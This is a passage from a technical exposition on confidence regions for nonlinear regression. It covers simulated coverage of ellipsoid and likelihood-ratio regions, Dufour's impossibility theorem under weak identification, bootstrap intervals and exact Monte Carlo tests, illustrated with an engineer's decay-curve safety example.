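The most precise comparison of the two standard regions comes from control engineering. In *Finite Sample Confidence Regions for Parameters in Prediction Error Identification*, Den Dekker, Bombois and Van den Hof simulated a dynamic system whose output depends on its two previous outputs and two previous inputs. The measurements contained Gaussian noise, and the fitted model had the same form as the system, with four unknown parameters. They generated 50,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes, up to 1,000 observations, and built five nominal 95% confidence regions from each data set.

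The coverage of all five regions approached 95% as n grew. At small n, the ellipsoid was unreliable, while the likelihood-ratio region was much closer to 95% but still fell short. Only the lack-of-fit region had the stated coverage at every sample size, as the theory predicts. The results were similar with other systems of the same kind and with inputs that varied between data sets.

The other two regions help explain why the ellipsoid is unreliable. Both start from an exact equation for the estimation error instead of a Taylor expansion. One fixes its shape using the estimate θ̂, as the ellipsoid does, and was also unreliable at small n. The other recalculates part of its shape at each candidate θ and performed relatively well. This suggests that much of the ellipsoid's error comes from replacing the derivatives at the true parameter with those at the estimate. The likelihood-ratio and lack-of-fit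 regions also evaluate the model at each candidate, so they take longer to compute.

With real data, the true parameters are unknown, so researchers can only compare the regions with each other. Vugrin, Swiler and Roberts, in *Confidence region estimation techniques for nonlinear regression*, calculated linearised, F-test and log-likelihood regions for one synthetic problem and two sets of well tests used to estimate the hydraulic properties of groundwater systems. The F-test and log-likelihood regions were similar, but the linearised regions differed from both. This difference suggests that the linear approximation may be inaccurate. The similarity of the other two does not show that they contain the true parameters as often as they should, because both take their thresholds from large-sample theory.

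### Coverage depends on the true parameters

Peddada and Haseman (2005), in *Analysis of Nonlinear Regression Models*, tested linearised intervals on the Hill model, which toxicologists use to describe how a response rises with the dose of a chemical:

f(x) = b·xᵈ/(xᵈ + cᵈ).

Here b is the maximum response, c is the dose that produces half of it, and d controls the steepness. The simulated experiments used five doses from 0 to 125, with 3, 10 or 20 animals at each dose, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Each coverage figure comes from 1,000 simulated experiments at a nominal level of 95%. The table compares two sets of true values, both with d = 1.

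| n | b = 25, c = 125: interval for b | b = 25, c = 125: interval for c | b = 100, c = 50: interval for b | b = 100, c = 50: interval for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 71% | 92% | 91% |
| 50 | 85% | 82% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 89% | 86% | 95% | 94% |

The model, doses and noise are the same for both sets of true values. When c = 125, the highest dose produces only half of the maximum response, so no dose covers the upper half of the curve and b has to be estimated by extrapolation. A hundred observations are not enough for nearly correct coverage with the first set of true values, although fifty are enough with the second. Pointwise validity allows the required sample size to depend on the true parameters in this way.

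The lowest coverage in the study was 66%, for b at n = 15 with b = 25, c = 125 and d = 1.5. In the same experiments, the interval for d contained the true value almost every time. An alternative estimate of the covariance matrix raised the coverage for b from 66% to 75%, still far below the nominal level.

Such failures were uncommon for single parameters in a larger survey of published examples. Chen and Jennrich (1995), in *Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression*, simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 14 models, using one set of true values per model. The models had 40 parameters in total. For 35 of them, the 95% interval contained the true value in 93.5% to 96.6% of the data sets. For the other five, it did so in 83.2% to 89.8%.

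The model closest to the decay example is θ₁(1 − exp(−θ₂x)), a curve that rises exponentially to a plateau. With six observations, a rate of 0.53 and noise equal to 13% of the plateau, the intervals covered the plateau in 94.0% of data sets and the rate in 94.2%. For a power curve θ₁x^θ₂ with 43 observations, the intervals covered θ₁ in only 86.3% of data sets. The number of observations is therefore a poor guide to coverage when comparing different models.

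Another exponential model, θ₁ + θ₂ exp(θ₃x), had coverages of 85.1% for θ₁ and 84.1% for θ₂, but 94.1% for the rate θ₃. This curve hardly begins to level off over the measured range, so the data provide little information about its final level. The engineer's decay model has a known final level of zero. If a sensor offset made that level unknown, the good results for the two-parameter curve would no longer be a suitable comparison.

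### Predicting when an interval will fail

The curvature measures of Bates and Watts can be used without simulation to warn of a poor linear approximation, but Cook and Witmer found that they can flag a good approximation or miss a bad one. In an example of the first error, Cook and Witmer fitted a three-parameter growth curve to 35 observations of the weights of turkeys on different diets. The parameter-effects curvature was 1.14, about twice the cut-off for trusting the linear approximation. Yet the linearised interval for the parameter that controls the curve's bend was −9.58 to −4.67, close to the exact interval of −9.68 to −5.06, and the joint regions also agreed fairly well.

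The opposite error occurred in their ratio model. When the estimated first mean was only three standard errors from zero and the estimated ratio was zero, the curvature was 0.33, below the cut-off of 0.41. But the exact interval for the ratio was 32% longer than the linearised one, and the joint regions had visibly different shapes.

Cook and Witmer compared the shapes of regions and left a comparison of their coverage probabilities to later work. A mismatch in shape is a reason to check the coverage, but does not show how high the coverage is. In this model, the linearised interval can be much shorter than the exact one, yet it contains the true ratio in at least 95% of data sets when that ratio is zero. At other true ratios the coverage may be lower.

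Chen and Jennrich designed a diagnostic that estimates coverage directly, for any quantity g(θ) calculated from the parameters. It starts from the fitted curve and moves the data a distance x in the direction that changes the estimate of g fastest. After refitting the model, one calculates

z(x) = (new estimate of g − original estimate of g)/a(x),

where σ·a(x) is the standard error of g at the new fit. If the linear approximation is perfect, z(x) = x. Otherwise the plot of z bends, and the index γ = σz″(0) measures the bend at the origin. When σ is known, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval is the probability that |z(x)| ≤ 1.96σ, where x is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

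A rougher version that uses only γ estimated coverage at between 85.2% and 91.6% for the five poorly covered parameters, within about three percentage points of the simulated values. The index also identifies parametrisations that cause poor coverage. In one growth model, replacing a parameter by its logarithm changed γ from −1.56 to −0.09 and raised the simulated coverage from 83.2% to 95.7%, with the same curve and noise.

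For the decay curve with A = 1, k = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the index for k is −0.11, and the estimated coverage of its 95% interval is 95%. The index for the safety quantity A exp(−6k) is larger in magnitude, at −0.34, and refitting the curve to shifted data gives an estimated coverage of about 93%. This two-sided coverage is close to nominal, but it does not show how uneven the errors are. The interval lies entirely below the true value in about 7% of data sets and entirely above it in fewer than 1%, whereas the nominal rate is 2.5% on each side. An interval that is too low understates the quantity the verifier has to bound, which can lead to a false certificate when the system is unsafe.

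The diagnostic has two weaknesses. First, it treats the surface of predictions as flat, so it ignores intrinsic curvature. Chen and Jennrich justify this by noting that intrinsic curvature is small in most published problems. Second, it needs the true parameter, for which they substitute the estimate. If the intervals perform badly near the true parameter, noise can move the estimate to a region where they perform well, and the diagnostic then wrongly indicates that the intervals are reliable.

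### What a simulation can establish

A region's confidence level is its lowest coverage over all possible true parameters, but a simulation estimates the coverage at only one. A simulation can therefore show that a region falls short of its stated confidence level, but cannot by itself show that the region reaches it. Apart from simulation error, the 66% coverage in the Hill model means that the interval's confidence level at n = 15 is at most 66%. The coverage of about 94% for the exponential curve with six observations gives no lower limit on the confidence level, because coverage might be lower at another plateau or rate.

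Testing more parameter values still leaves others untested. Suppose the engineer simulates the likelihood-ratio region for the decay curve at 20 amplitudes and 20 rates, with 50,000 data sets for each pair. These 20 million data sets would give the coverage at 400 pairs, each to within about 0.2 percentage points. To draw conclusions about coverage between the grid points, the engineer would also need a proof of how quickly it can change with A and k. The grid also omits amplitudes below its smallest value, and the curvature of the model grows without limit as A approaches zero.

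Coverage also depends on the simulated noise. The studies above mainly used independent Gaussian noise, as the fitting methods assume. Peddada and Haseman cite simulations by Simonoff and Tsai (1986) in which the coverage of nominal 95% regions fell as low as 75% without outliers and about 15% with them. Coverage measured with Gaussian noise is therefore a poor guide to coverage for a sensor whose readings are occasionally far off.

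Fitting software can introduce errors too. Boggs and Donaldson started each search for the best fit at the true parameter values, to test the regions rather than the search algorithm. An engineer has to start from a guess. If the search stops at a local minimum, the resulting ellipsoid has the wrong centre, and its coverage may be lower than the simulation indicated.

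## When can no bounded region be valid?

A simulation grid for the decay curve always leaves out the smallest amplitudes, which determine the ellipsoid's confidence level. As the amplitude A approaches zero, the data provide less and less information about the rate k, which has no upper limit. Every region for k with a positive confidence level must therefore be unbounded for some data sets, so the ellipsoid, which is always bounded, has confidence level zero at every sample size.

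### The decay curve at low amplitude

*Theory of Weak Identification in Semiparametric Models* (2019) considers regression models of the form y = π m(x; β) + ε. When π = 0, β drops out of the model and is unidentified, meaning different values of β give data with the same distribution. When π is close to zero, β is weakly identified. In the decay model, π is the amplitude A and β is the rate k.

Suppose A = 0.001, a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. Then, whatever the value of k, the eight readings are almost pure noise, and the probability of any event that depends on them is within 1.1 percentage points of its probability when A = 0.

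Any method that always gives a finite interval for k has a confidence level of zero. When the data are pure noise, there is a number K that lies above the whole interval in at least 99% of data sets. If the true rate is larger than K and the true amplitude is 0.001, the interval contains the true rate in at most about 2% of data sets. A smaller amplitude and a larger K bring the coverage as close to zero as we like.

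More data do not help, because if the engineer takes each of the eight measurements m times, an amplitude of 0.001/√m gives data just as close to pure noise as before. Yet for any fixed A and k, the ellipsoid's coverage tends to 95% as m grows, so the ellipsoid is pointwise valid but not uniformly valid.

### The theorems of Gleser and Hwang and of Dufour

Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved the first general result of this kind in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*. Their result covers ratios of regression coefficients and most models in which the measurement conditions xᵢ also contain errors. For key parameters of these models, no confidence interval has both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length.

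Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to discrete data, more general parameter spaces and functions of the parameters that jump. His theorem concerns a quantity ψ(θ), such as k, and has three main assumptions:

- There is a set of values of ψ, each of which occurs at parameters arbitrarily close to a troublesome set. In the decay model, this set is A = 0, and every k > 0 occurs next to it.
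- As θ approaches the troublesome set with ψ held at any of these values, the distribution of the data tends to the same limit P₀. Here P₀ is pure noise.
- The region contains ψ(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ for every θ outside the troublesome set.

Another technical condition concerns the boundary between data sets whose region contains a given value and those whose region does not. Bertanha and Moreira point out that it is unnecessary when the distributions converge in a stronger sense, as they do in the decay model.

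The proof is short. Fix a rate k₁ and let A shrink to zero. At every A > 0 the region C contains k₁ with probability at least 1 − δ. These probabilities converge to the probability under pure noise, so

P₀(k₁ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The limit P₀ is the same for every k₁, so under pure noise the region must contain each possible rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Therefore, for any number M, the region extends beyond M with probability at least 1 − δ. Letting M go to infinity gives

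P₀(C is unbounded) ≥ 1 − δ.

With Gaussian noise, any set of data that has positive probability under one parameter value has positive probability under all of them. A valid region is therefore unbounded with positive probability at every A and k, even where the data are very informative. A region that is bounded with probability one at even a single parameter value has confidence level zero.

The proof uses only positive amplitudes, so excluding A = 0 from the model changes nothing. Dufour calls such an exclusion "totally insufficient".

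Knowing the amplitude, say A = 1, is not enough either. If k is very large, the curve falls almost to zero before the first measurement at t = 0.5, and the data are again nearly pure noise. Moss (2019), in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, states the theorem in a form that covers this case, where the parameter goes to infinity while the distribution of the data converges. He applies it to a model of how scientific journals select studies, and recommends Bayesian credible regions, which remain well-behaved there. But a credible region that is bounded for every data set still has confidence level zero in such a model.

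The theorem does not apply to every function of the parameters, so a prediction can have a valid finite bound even when k does not. For example, the safety quantity A exp(−6k) is never larger than A exp(−4k), the true value at the last measurement. Adding 1.645 × 0.1 to the last reading therefore gives a finite upper limit for the safety quantity that is correct with probability at least 95% for every A and k. On average this limit is 0.30, which is too high to prove that the quantity stays below 0.2.

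### Coverage near the unidentified point

Murray and Urquiza (2017), in *Do Estimated Taylor Rules Suffer from Weak Identification?*, simulated a nonlinear least-squares model with a similar weakness. In the model, a central bank sets its interest rate to ρ times the previous rate plus 1 − ρ times a target that depends on expected inflation. The parameter of interest is how strongly the target depends on expected inflation. It is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so it drops out of the model when ρ = 1.

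With 25 observations, tests based on the linearised standard error had a nominal error rate of 5%. As ρ approached 1, they rejected the true value in up to 38% of data sets when inflation was independent over time, and in up to 44% when it was persistent. The corresponding intervals therefore covered the true value in as few as 62% and 56% of data sets. For ρ below 0.7, the intervals worked well. In four published studies, more accurate intervals overturned more than half of the results supporting a common claim about central-bank policy.

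These coverages are far from zero because the simulations held the true parameter fixed. Bertanha and Moreira explain that error rates arbitrarily close to 100% appear only when the value under test also changes, as the true rate did in the argument with K above.

### Why better standard errors cannot help

The theorem applies to any region that is always bounded, however carefully its size was calculated. Dufour draws this conclusion for all intervals of the form

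estimate ± c × standard error,

where c is a finite constant. A corrected standard error may change the length of the interval, but the length remains finite. The same is true of an Edgeworth expansion, which refines the normal approximation using estimates of the unknown parameters. Bootstrapping the statistic also fails if it produces intervals that are always bounded. Only c = ∞ would guarantee the stated level at every parameter value.

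If the engineer calculates a valid region but passes it to the verifier only when it is bounded, and otherwise discards the data, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Tsao (1998) studied this practice for the models of Gleser and Hwang and found that, under some conditions, the lowest coverage among the data sets that give a finite interval is zero. The original procedure is valid partly because it can return unbounded regions.

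### Limiting the rate to a known interval

If the engineer knows from physics that k lies between 0.1 and 2, that whole interval is a bounded valid region, because it always contains the true rate. But by the continuity argument, any valid region must still contain each possible rate with probability at least 1 − δ when the data are pure noise.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that when data are uninformative about a quantity between 0 and 1, a valid region has an expected length of at least 1 − δ. This follows from integrating the coverage probability over all possible values. If the region is always an interval, it contains the whole range with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because it misses each endpoint with probability at most δ.

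For the decay curve, a valid 95% confidence interval for the rate must have an expected length under pure noise of at least 95% of 1.9, the length of the range from 0.1 to 2, or about 1.8. It must also cover that whole range in at least 90% of such data sets. In those cases, the verifier has to allow for every rate that was possible before the experiment. These figures change only slightly when A is positive but very small.

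This also lets the engineer check any proposed region by simulating pure noise and recording how often the region contains each k in the range. Apart from simulation error, the lowest of these frequencies is an upper limit on the region's confidence level. The check can show that a method is invalid but cannot prove that one is valid.

*Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) studies an economic model where people cluster at a threshold, such as an income at which the tax rate changes. For every sample size n, it gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected diameter of any valid region. A region built from exact binomial intervals comes within a constant factor of this bound, although these intervals are often wider than necessary.

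### Likelihood ratios with a bounded null distribution

A valid region needs a test whose error rate stays under control even where the parameter is unidentified. The oldest example is Fieller's method for the ratio ψ of two means, the problem that Cook and Witmer used to study curvature. Suppose the sample means ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are independent and Gaussian, each with known standard error s. At the true ratio, ȳ₂ − ψȳ₁ has mean zero and variance s²(1 + ψ²). The region contains every ψ with

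(ȳ₂ − ψȳ₁)² ≤ 3.84 s²(1 + ψ²).

The region's coverage is exactly 95% for every pair of means with a defined ratio. For very large ψ, the inequality reduces to ȳ₁² ≤ 3.84s², so the region is unbounded when ȳ₁ is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If the first mean is zero, this happens with probability 95%, the minimum the theorem allows.

For more complicated models, Dufour bounds the likelihood-ratio statistic by comparing the true parameter with a larger model that contains the original one. The larger model fits at least as well, so the comparison can only increase the statistic. In the decay example, the larger model can give each measurement time its own mean, with no connection between them. It fits the eight readings perfectly, which gives

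[S(θ*) − S(θ̂)]/σ² ≤ S(θ*)/σ².

For every A and k, the right-hand side has the same chi-square distribution that gave the region S(θ) ≤ 0.155. Raising the threshold from 5.99 to 15.5 therefore gives the likelihood-ratio region a confidence level of at least 95% at n = 8. The region S(θ) ≤ 0.155 has the same guarantee and is never larger, so there is no practical reason to prefer the enlarged region. Dufour does not claim that his own bound is very tight either. The important difference is that a finite threshold exists for the likelihood-ratio statistic but not for the statistic used to build the ellipsoid.

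The ordinary threshold of 5.99 also works well near A = 0, where the likelihood-ratio statistic depends on how closely the noise can resemble a decay curve. In the limit of low amplitude, the statistic exceeds 5.99 with probability at most about 2%, by a standard bound for the maximum of a Gaussian process. The usual likelihood-ratio region therefore has at least about 98% coverage in this limit, while the ellipsoid's coverage can be close to zero. This calculation does not establish the likelihood-ratio region's coverage at intermediate amplitudes.

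### Robust tests that are valid only in the limit

Some regions fall between those with a finite-sample guarantee and those that are only pointwise valid, because their confidence level tends to 1 − δ as n grows. Huwang constructed such sets for a model with errors in the xᵢ, after noting that all previously proposed sets had confidence level zero at any sample size. In *Estimation and Inference with Weak, Semi-strong, and Strong Identification*, Andrews and Cheng (2010) analysed the limiting level of standard confidence sets in a broad class of models, including a nonlinear regression, and introduced methods to make these sets robust to weak identification.

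Most of this work comes from economics, where a typical problem is to estimate how strongly consumption growth responds to interest rates. Since other factors affect both, economists use instruments, variables that help predict interest rates but are assumed to have no separate effect on consumption growth. When the instruments predict interest rates poorly, the response β is weakly identified.

The Anderson–Rubin test handles this by subtracting a candidate value β₀ times the interest rate from consumption growth and testing whether the instruments predict what remains. If β₀ is the true β, the instruments do not predict the remainder, however weak they are. *Identification, weak instruments and statistical inference in econometrics* (Dufour, 2003) shows that the test is exact at every sample size n for independent Gaussian errors with constant variance. For other errors, the test relies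 on a large-sample approximation.

The decay curve shows why such a test can be uniformly valid. Suppose the noise has a known standard deviation but is not Gaussian, and the engineer takes each measurement m times. At the true parameters, the average residual at each time equals the average noise, whatever A and k are. A chi-square test of these averages therefore has the same coverage at every A and k. By the central limit theorem, this coverage tends to 95% as m grows. How close it is to 95% at a given m depends on the shape of the noise distribution, so there is no finite-sample guarantee without further assumptions.

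Recent work extends uniform validity to more flexible models. *Pivotal and identification-robust nonparametric inference in linear IV models* (2026) allows the relationship between instruments and explanatory variables to have an unknown shape. Its test remains asymptotically valid even if the strength of this relationship falls to zero arbitrarily fast as n grows. The proof assumes the parameter lies in a closed, bounded set. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025) constructs confidence sets for treatment effects whose coverage stays correct in the limit when identification nearly or completely fails.

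Even with a valid test, software can calculate the region incorrectly. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, examined 158 specifications from five well-known economic applications. In more than 40% of them, the usual method, which tests a finite grid of parameter values, gave the wrong answer about whether the region was bounded. For the decay curve, a grid that stops at k = 5 would give an upper limit of 5 for a region that has none.

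For some tests, including the Anderson–Rubin test, we can find the region's boundaries exactly by solving polynomial equations. For more complicated tests, we can map the whole real line onto a finite interval, so that infinity becomes an endpoint that can be tested, and then approximate the test by a polynomial. If the approximation error is at most ε everywhere, the coverage changes by at most ε. In data for the United States, the conventional interval for the response of consumption growth runs from −0.09 to 0.20, which gives no sign of a problem. But one robust test gives the entire real line, and the Anderson–Rubin test gives an empty set, which is evidence against the model itself.

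### Experiments far from the unidentified point

Dufour himself gives the main reply to these results, which is that a reasonably powerful method rarely produces an unbounded region when the true parameters are far from the unidentified set. For the decay curve with A = 1 and k = 0.5, the region S(θ) ≤ 0.155 has no upper limit on k in fewer than one data set in ten million. At lower amplitudes, a flat line at zero often fits the data well enough to pass the test, and the region then contains every rate. With k = 0.5, this happens in about 25% of data sets at A = 0.3 and 89% at A = 0.1.

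The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to use the ellipsoid, because they must know the distance from the unidentified set. *Weak Identification with Bounds in a Class of Minimum Distance Models* (2020) measures this distance relative to the sample size. Identification is weak if the signal strength shrinks fast enough that its product with √n stays finite. For the decay curve, the relevant quantity is A√m/σ times a factor that depends on k, so amplitude and repetitions trade off as they did for the curvatures.

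The engineer needs a positive lower limit on A and an upper limit on k to rule out both problems. If A is known to lie between 0.5 and 2, and k between 0.1 and 1, the ellipsoid becomes uniformly valid as the number of repetitions grows. Its coverage with eight observations would still need a separate proof. The limits on A and k must come from outside the data, for example from the physics of the system or a separate calibration with its own error probability. An estimate of A = 1 from the same eight readings cannot replace them, because the guarantee has to hold before the engineer knows the estimate.

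If no such limits are available, the engineer can let the data determine how long the experiment lasts. *Sequential Confidence Regions in Inverse Regression Problems* (Hwang and Liu, 1990) constructs an interval for ratios of regression coefficients that has a positive confidence level and is shorter than any chosen length. The engineer has to check after every observation whether to stop, because a plan with a fixed number of stages cannot guarantee both properties.

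## Do bootstrap regions carry a finite-sample guarantee?

The ellipsoid and the likelihood-ratio region take their thresholds from large-sample theory, while a bootstrap region takes its threshold from data sets simulated from the fitted model. SAS offers bootstrap intervals in its nonlinear regression procedure because the default intervals are only asymptotically valid. *A Toolbox for Nonlinear Regression in R*, a guide to a software package, describes resampling as less reliant on asymptotic distributions. Most bootstrap regions have no finite-sample guarantee, because the simulations use the estimated parameters instead of the true ones. However, an engineer who knows the distribution of the noise can obtain exact coverage by simulating at every candidate parameter.

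### Generating artificial data

A bootstrap for nonlinear regression starts from the best fit θ̂ and its residuals rᵢ, and repeats three steps B times, where B is often 1,000 or more:

1. Generate artificial noise ε*ᵢ for each observation.
2. Form artificial data y*ᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ̂) + ε*ᵢ.
3. Refit the model to these data, which gives a new estimate θ̂*.

The common versions differ only in how they generate the noise:

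- The parametric bootstrap draws it from an assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian with the estimated variance s².
- The residual bootstrap draws it at random from the n residuals, with replacement.
- The wild bootstrap multiplies each residual by a random number with mean zero and variance one, for instance +1 or −1 according to a coin flip. Each observation keeps a residual of its own size, so the noise variance can differ between observations.

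Residuals tend to be smaller than the noise because the fitted curve follows part of the noise. In a linear model with two parameters and eight observations, their root mean square is about 87% of the noise's standard deviation. *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 2001) corrects for this by multiplying the residuals by √(n/(n − p)). The correction does not add information. With eight observations, a residual bootstrap sample contains on average about five different residuals, and choosing each residual's sign by coin flip can produce at most 256 different data sets.

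### From simulated estimates to a region

The percentile method is the simplest way to get an interval. For the decay rate k, it takes the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated estimates k̂*.

The studentised method, also known as percentile-t, divides each simulated error by its own standard error:

t* = (k̂* − k̂)/s*ₖ.

The interval runs from k̂ − b·sₖ to k̂ − a·sₖ, where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* and sₖ is the standard error from the real data. For several parameters, a simulated threshold likewise replaces the ellipsoid's usual one. Davidson and MacKinnon point out that a studentised interval, like the ordinary one, depends on the parametrisation.

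Test inversion avoids this problem if it uses a statistic such as the likelihood ratio. For each candidate k, the engineer fits the amplitude with k held fixed, simulates data from the resulting pair, and keeps the candidate unless the observed statistic is among the largest 5% of the simulated ones. This takes much more computation, because every candidate needs its own simulations. Davidson and MacKinnon save time by starting each refit at the parameters that generated the artificial data and taking only two to four steps. They also reuse the same random numbers for every candidate, because simulation error can otherwise keep the search for the interval's endpoints from converging. Their method is limited to single parameters because they knew of no efficient way to trace the boundary of a joint region, although a verifier needs a joint region for the decay curve.

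### Simulating at the wrong parameter

Let T(y, θ) be the statistic that decides whether a region contains θ, and let q(θ) be the 1 − δ point of its distribution when θ is the true parameter. A region with the threshold q(θ*) would have exact coverage. The percentile and studentised methods simulate at the estimate, so even with unlimited simulations they can only find q(θ̂), and the coverage becomes

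P(T(y, θ*) ≤ q(θ̂)).

The coverage equals 1 − δ if T is pivotal, meaning its distribution is the same for all parameter values. Consider a linear model with two parameters, eight observations and Gaussian noise of unknown variance. A parametric bootstrap of the unscaled estimation errors gives a nominal 95% ellipsoid with threshold 5.99s², where s² is the estimated noise variance. Its coverage is only 87.5%, because s² is sometimes much smaller than the true variance. If we divide each simulated error by the variance estimate from the same simulated data set, the bootstrap gives the exact F threshold of 10.3s². This works because the scaled statistic is pivotal, so simulating at the estimated parameters gives the same distribution as simulating at the true ones.

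In the decay model, the distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic changes with the parameters, even when σ is known. Its 95% point is close to 5.99 for large amplitudes, but at most about 4.2 as the amplitude approaches zero. If noise makes the estimated amplitude much too small, the bootstrap may use a threshold near 4.2 when the correct value is near 5.99. A threshold fixed at 4.2 would reduce coverage at large amplitudes to about 88%.

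The consequences are worse for proportions. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) cites a proof by Wang that every bootstrap interval for a function of proportions has confidence level zero, whatever the sample size and nominal level. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.0001, 99% of samples of 100 tosses contain no heads. The estimate from such a sample is zero, so every simulated sample also has no heads, and the percentile interval is the single point zero, which excludes the true probability.

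### Consistency and faster error rates

Under suitable conditions the bootstrap is consistent, meaning that for each fixed θ* the simulated distribution approaches the true one as n grows, so the region is pointwise valid. In *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters*, Dufour (2006) requires the limiting distribution of the statistic to vary continuously with the unknown parameters, and notes that the bootstrap can fail even in the limit when it does not.

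The main theoretical advantage of the bootstrap is that its coverage error can shrink quickly as the sample size n grows. For a two-sided interval, the error can shrink like n^(−3/2) if the statistic is pivotal in the limit and the model is smooth enough. Davidson and MacKinnon report this rate for a method by Hu and Kalbfleisch that avoids refitting the model by resampling each observation's contribution to the score. But as with the higher-order likelihood corrections, the constant multiplying the rate is unknown, so the rate gives no lower bound on the coverage at n = 8.

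The percentile and studentised intervals for k are also always bounded, so by Dufour's theorem their confidence level is zero. A region found by inverting a likelihood-ratio test, however, can be unbounded.

In small samples, faster asymptotic rates are a poor guide to performance. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) compares the studentised interval with the BCa interval, a percentile interval corrected for bias and skewness. When n is small, the BCa interval's coverage is very often far below nominal. The studentised interval comes much closer, but it is very long, partly because some resamples omit some observations. The paper develops shorter studentised intervals whose coverage is still much higher than that of BCa.

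### Bounds on the bootstrap's error

A few theorems bound the error of a bootstrap region at a fixed n. *Bootstrap confidence sets under model misspecification* (Spokoiny and Zhilova, 2015) gives the most relevant one, which concerns likelihood-ratio regions. Its multiplier bootstrap keeps the data unchanged and multiplies each observation's term in the log-likelihood by a random weight with mean one and variance one. Refitting with many sets of weights simulates the distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic, and the 1 − δ quantile of the simulated values becomes the region's threshold.

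For independent, identically distributed observations, they prove under regularity conditions that the coverage differs from 1 − δ by at most

C·((p + x)³/n)^(1/8),

where C is a constant and x controls the probability that the approximations in the proof fail. The supplement to the paper defines the full error term explicitly, but it involves properties of the unknown data distribution, so an engineer cannot calculate it from the data alone.

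The rate would make the bound useless for the decay curve even if the constant were known. With p = 2, n = 8, C = 1 and x = 0, the bound is 1, which any coverage satisfies. Reducing it to one percentage point would take 8 × 10¹⁶ observations. Spokoiny and Zhilova describe the bound as mainly of theoretical interest. They obtain a better rate of 1/√n for a single parameter, again with an unspecified constant.

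Their simulations show much smaller errors than the theorem allows. They fitted polynomials to 50 observations with Gaussian noise and measured the coverage of nominal 95% regions over 10,000 data sets:

| Parameters | Weights of 0 or 2 | Gaussian weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 94.9% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 95.0% | 82.7% |

The noise variance was known and the model linear, so the ordinary chi-square threshold would have given exactly 95% coverage in every row. Every deviation from 95% in the table therefore comes from the bootstrap. The apparently perfect result for Gaussian weights with ten parameters is partly a coincidence, since the same method covered the true parameters in only 64.4% of data sets at a nominal level of 75%. The multiplier bootstrap is more useful when the model is wrong. Its regions then cover the best-fitting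 parameters, but they become too large if the model is badly wrong.

*Simultaneous likelihood-based bootstrap confidence sets for a large number of models* (Zhilova, 2015) extends the theory to K models at once if (log K)¹²p³/n is small, where p is the largest number of parameters in any model. For ten models with two parameters each, the sample size n would have to be much larger than 180,000.

### Bootstrap error radii in control

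Some work on learning-based control has used the bootstrap to decide how much model error a controller must tolerate. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) studied systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus Gaussian noise. Their procedure estimates the two unknown matrices that describe the system by least squares, simulates new experiments from the estimates, refits the matrices, and records how far the refitted matrices are from the original estimates. For each matrix, the 1 − δ percentile of these distances gives an error radius. The procedure then designs a controller that stabilises every system within the two radii.

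The stability proof does not cover the real system if the true matrices lie outside the bootstrap radii, and the bootstrap gives no finite-sample bound on the probability that they do. The model is linear, but its explanatory variables are earlier states, so the distribution of the estimation error depends on the unknown matrices. Dean and colleagues write that the coverage is "intuitively" about 1 − δ, and support this with simulations in which the bootstrap radii approximated the true estimation errors well. For mission-critical systems, they recommend their proven bounds instead.

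Those bounds are much larger. With three state variables, one input and δ = 0.05, their main theorem requires at least 103 independent experiments and uses only the last step of each. If the inputs and the noise have variance one, the guaranteed error radius for the input matrix after 103 experiments is 9.0. In their simulations with systems of this size, the norm of the input matrix never exceeded 1.73. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would take about 840,000 experiments.

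They also prove a less conservative bound that uses the observed states and inputs. It holds at finite sample sizes for independent samples with Gaussian noise. The 2017 bounds could not use dependent measurements, such as all the steps of one experiment, but later work by the group gave similar guarantees for them, which removed one of the original reasons for using the bootstrap. These guarantees rely on the model being linear in the unknown matrices, so they do not carry over directly to the decay curve.

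### An exact test when the noise distribution is known

Monte Carlo tests, which Dwass proposed in 1957 and Barnard in 1963, simulate data at the candidate parameter itself. For the decay curve with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation 0.1, the test of a candidate pair (A, k) works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the real data and calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic T₀ = [S(A, k) − S(θ̂)]/σ².
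2. Simulate 19 data sets from the candidate pair, fit the model to each, and calculate their statistics T₁ to T₁₉ in the same way.
3. Reject the pair if T₀ is the largest of the 20 values.

When the candidate is the true pair, the real data come from the same distribution as the simulated data. Each of the 20 statistics is then equally likely to be the largest, so the test rejects the true pair with probability exactly 1/20. The region of all pairs the test does not reject therefore has exactly 95% coverage at n = 8, for every A and k.

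For B simulations, Dufour defines the p-value as

p̂ = (1 + number of simulated statistics ≥ T₀)/(B + 1)

and rejects the candidate if p̂ ≤ δ. He proves that the error rate is exactly δ whenever δ(B + 1) is a whole number and ties have probability zero. The proof does not use the chi-square distribution or any large-sample approximation. It does not even require the fitting software to find the best fit. If the search sometimes stops at a local minimum, the ranking is still fair as long as the software treats all 20 data sets in the same way.

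For the earlier data set whose eight values lie exactly on the true curve, the unsafe pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2 has a statistic of 14.2, and a safe pair such as A = 0.8, k = 0.35 has a statistic of 2.7. The largest of 19 simulated statistics is typically about 6.7. The table shows how often the test would reject a candidate if its simulated statistics roughly follow the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. This approximation affects the figures in the table but not the coverage guarantee.

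| Observed statistic T₀ | Rejected with 19 simulations | Rejected with 999 simulations |
|---|---|---|
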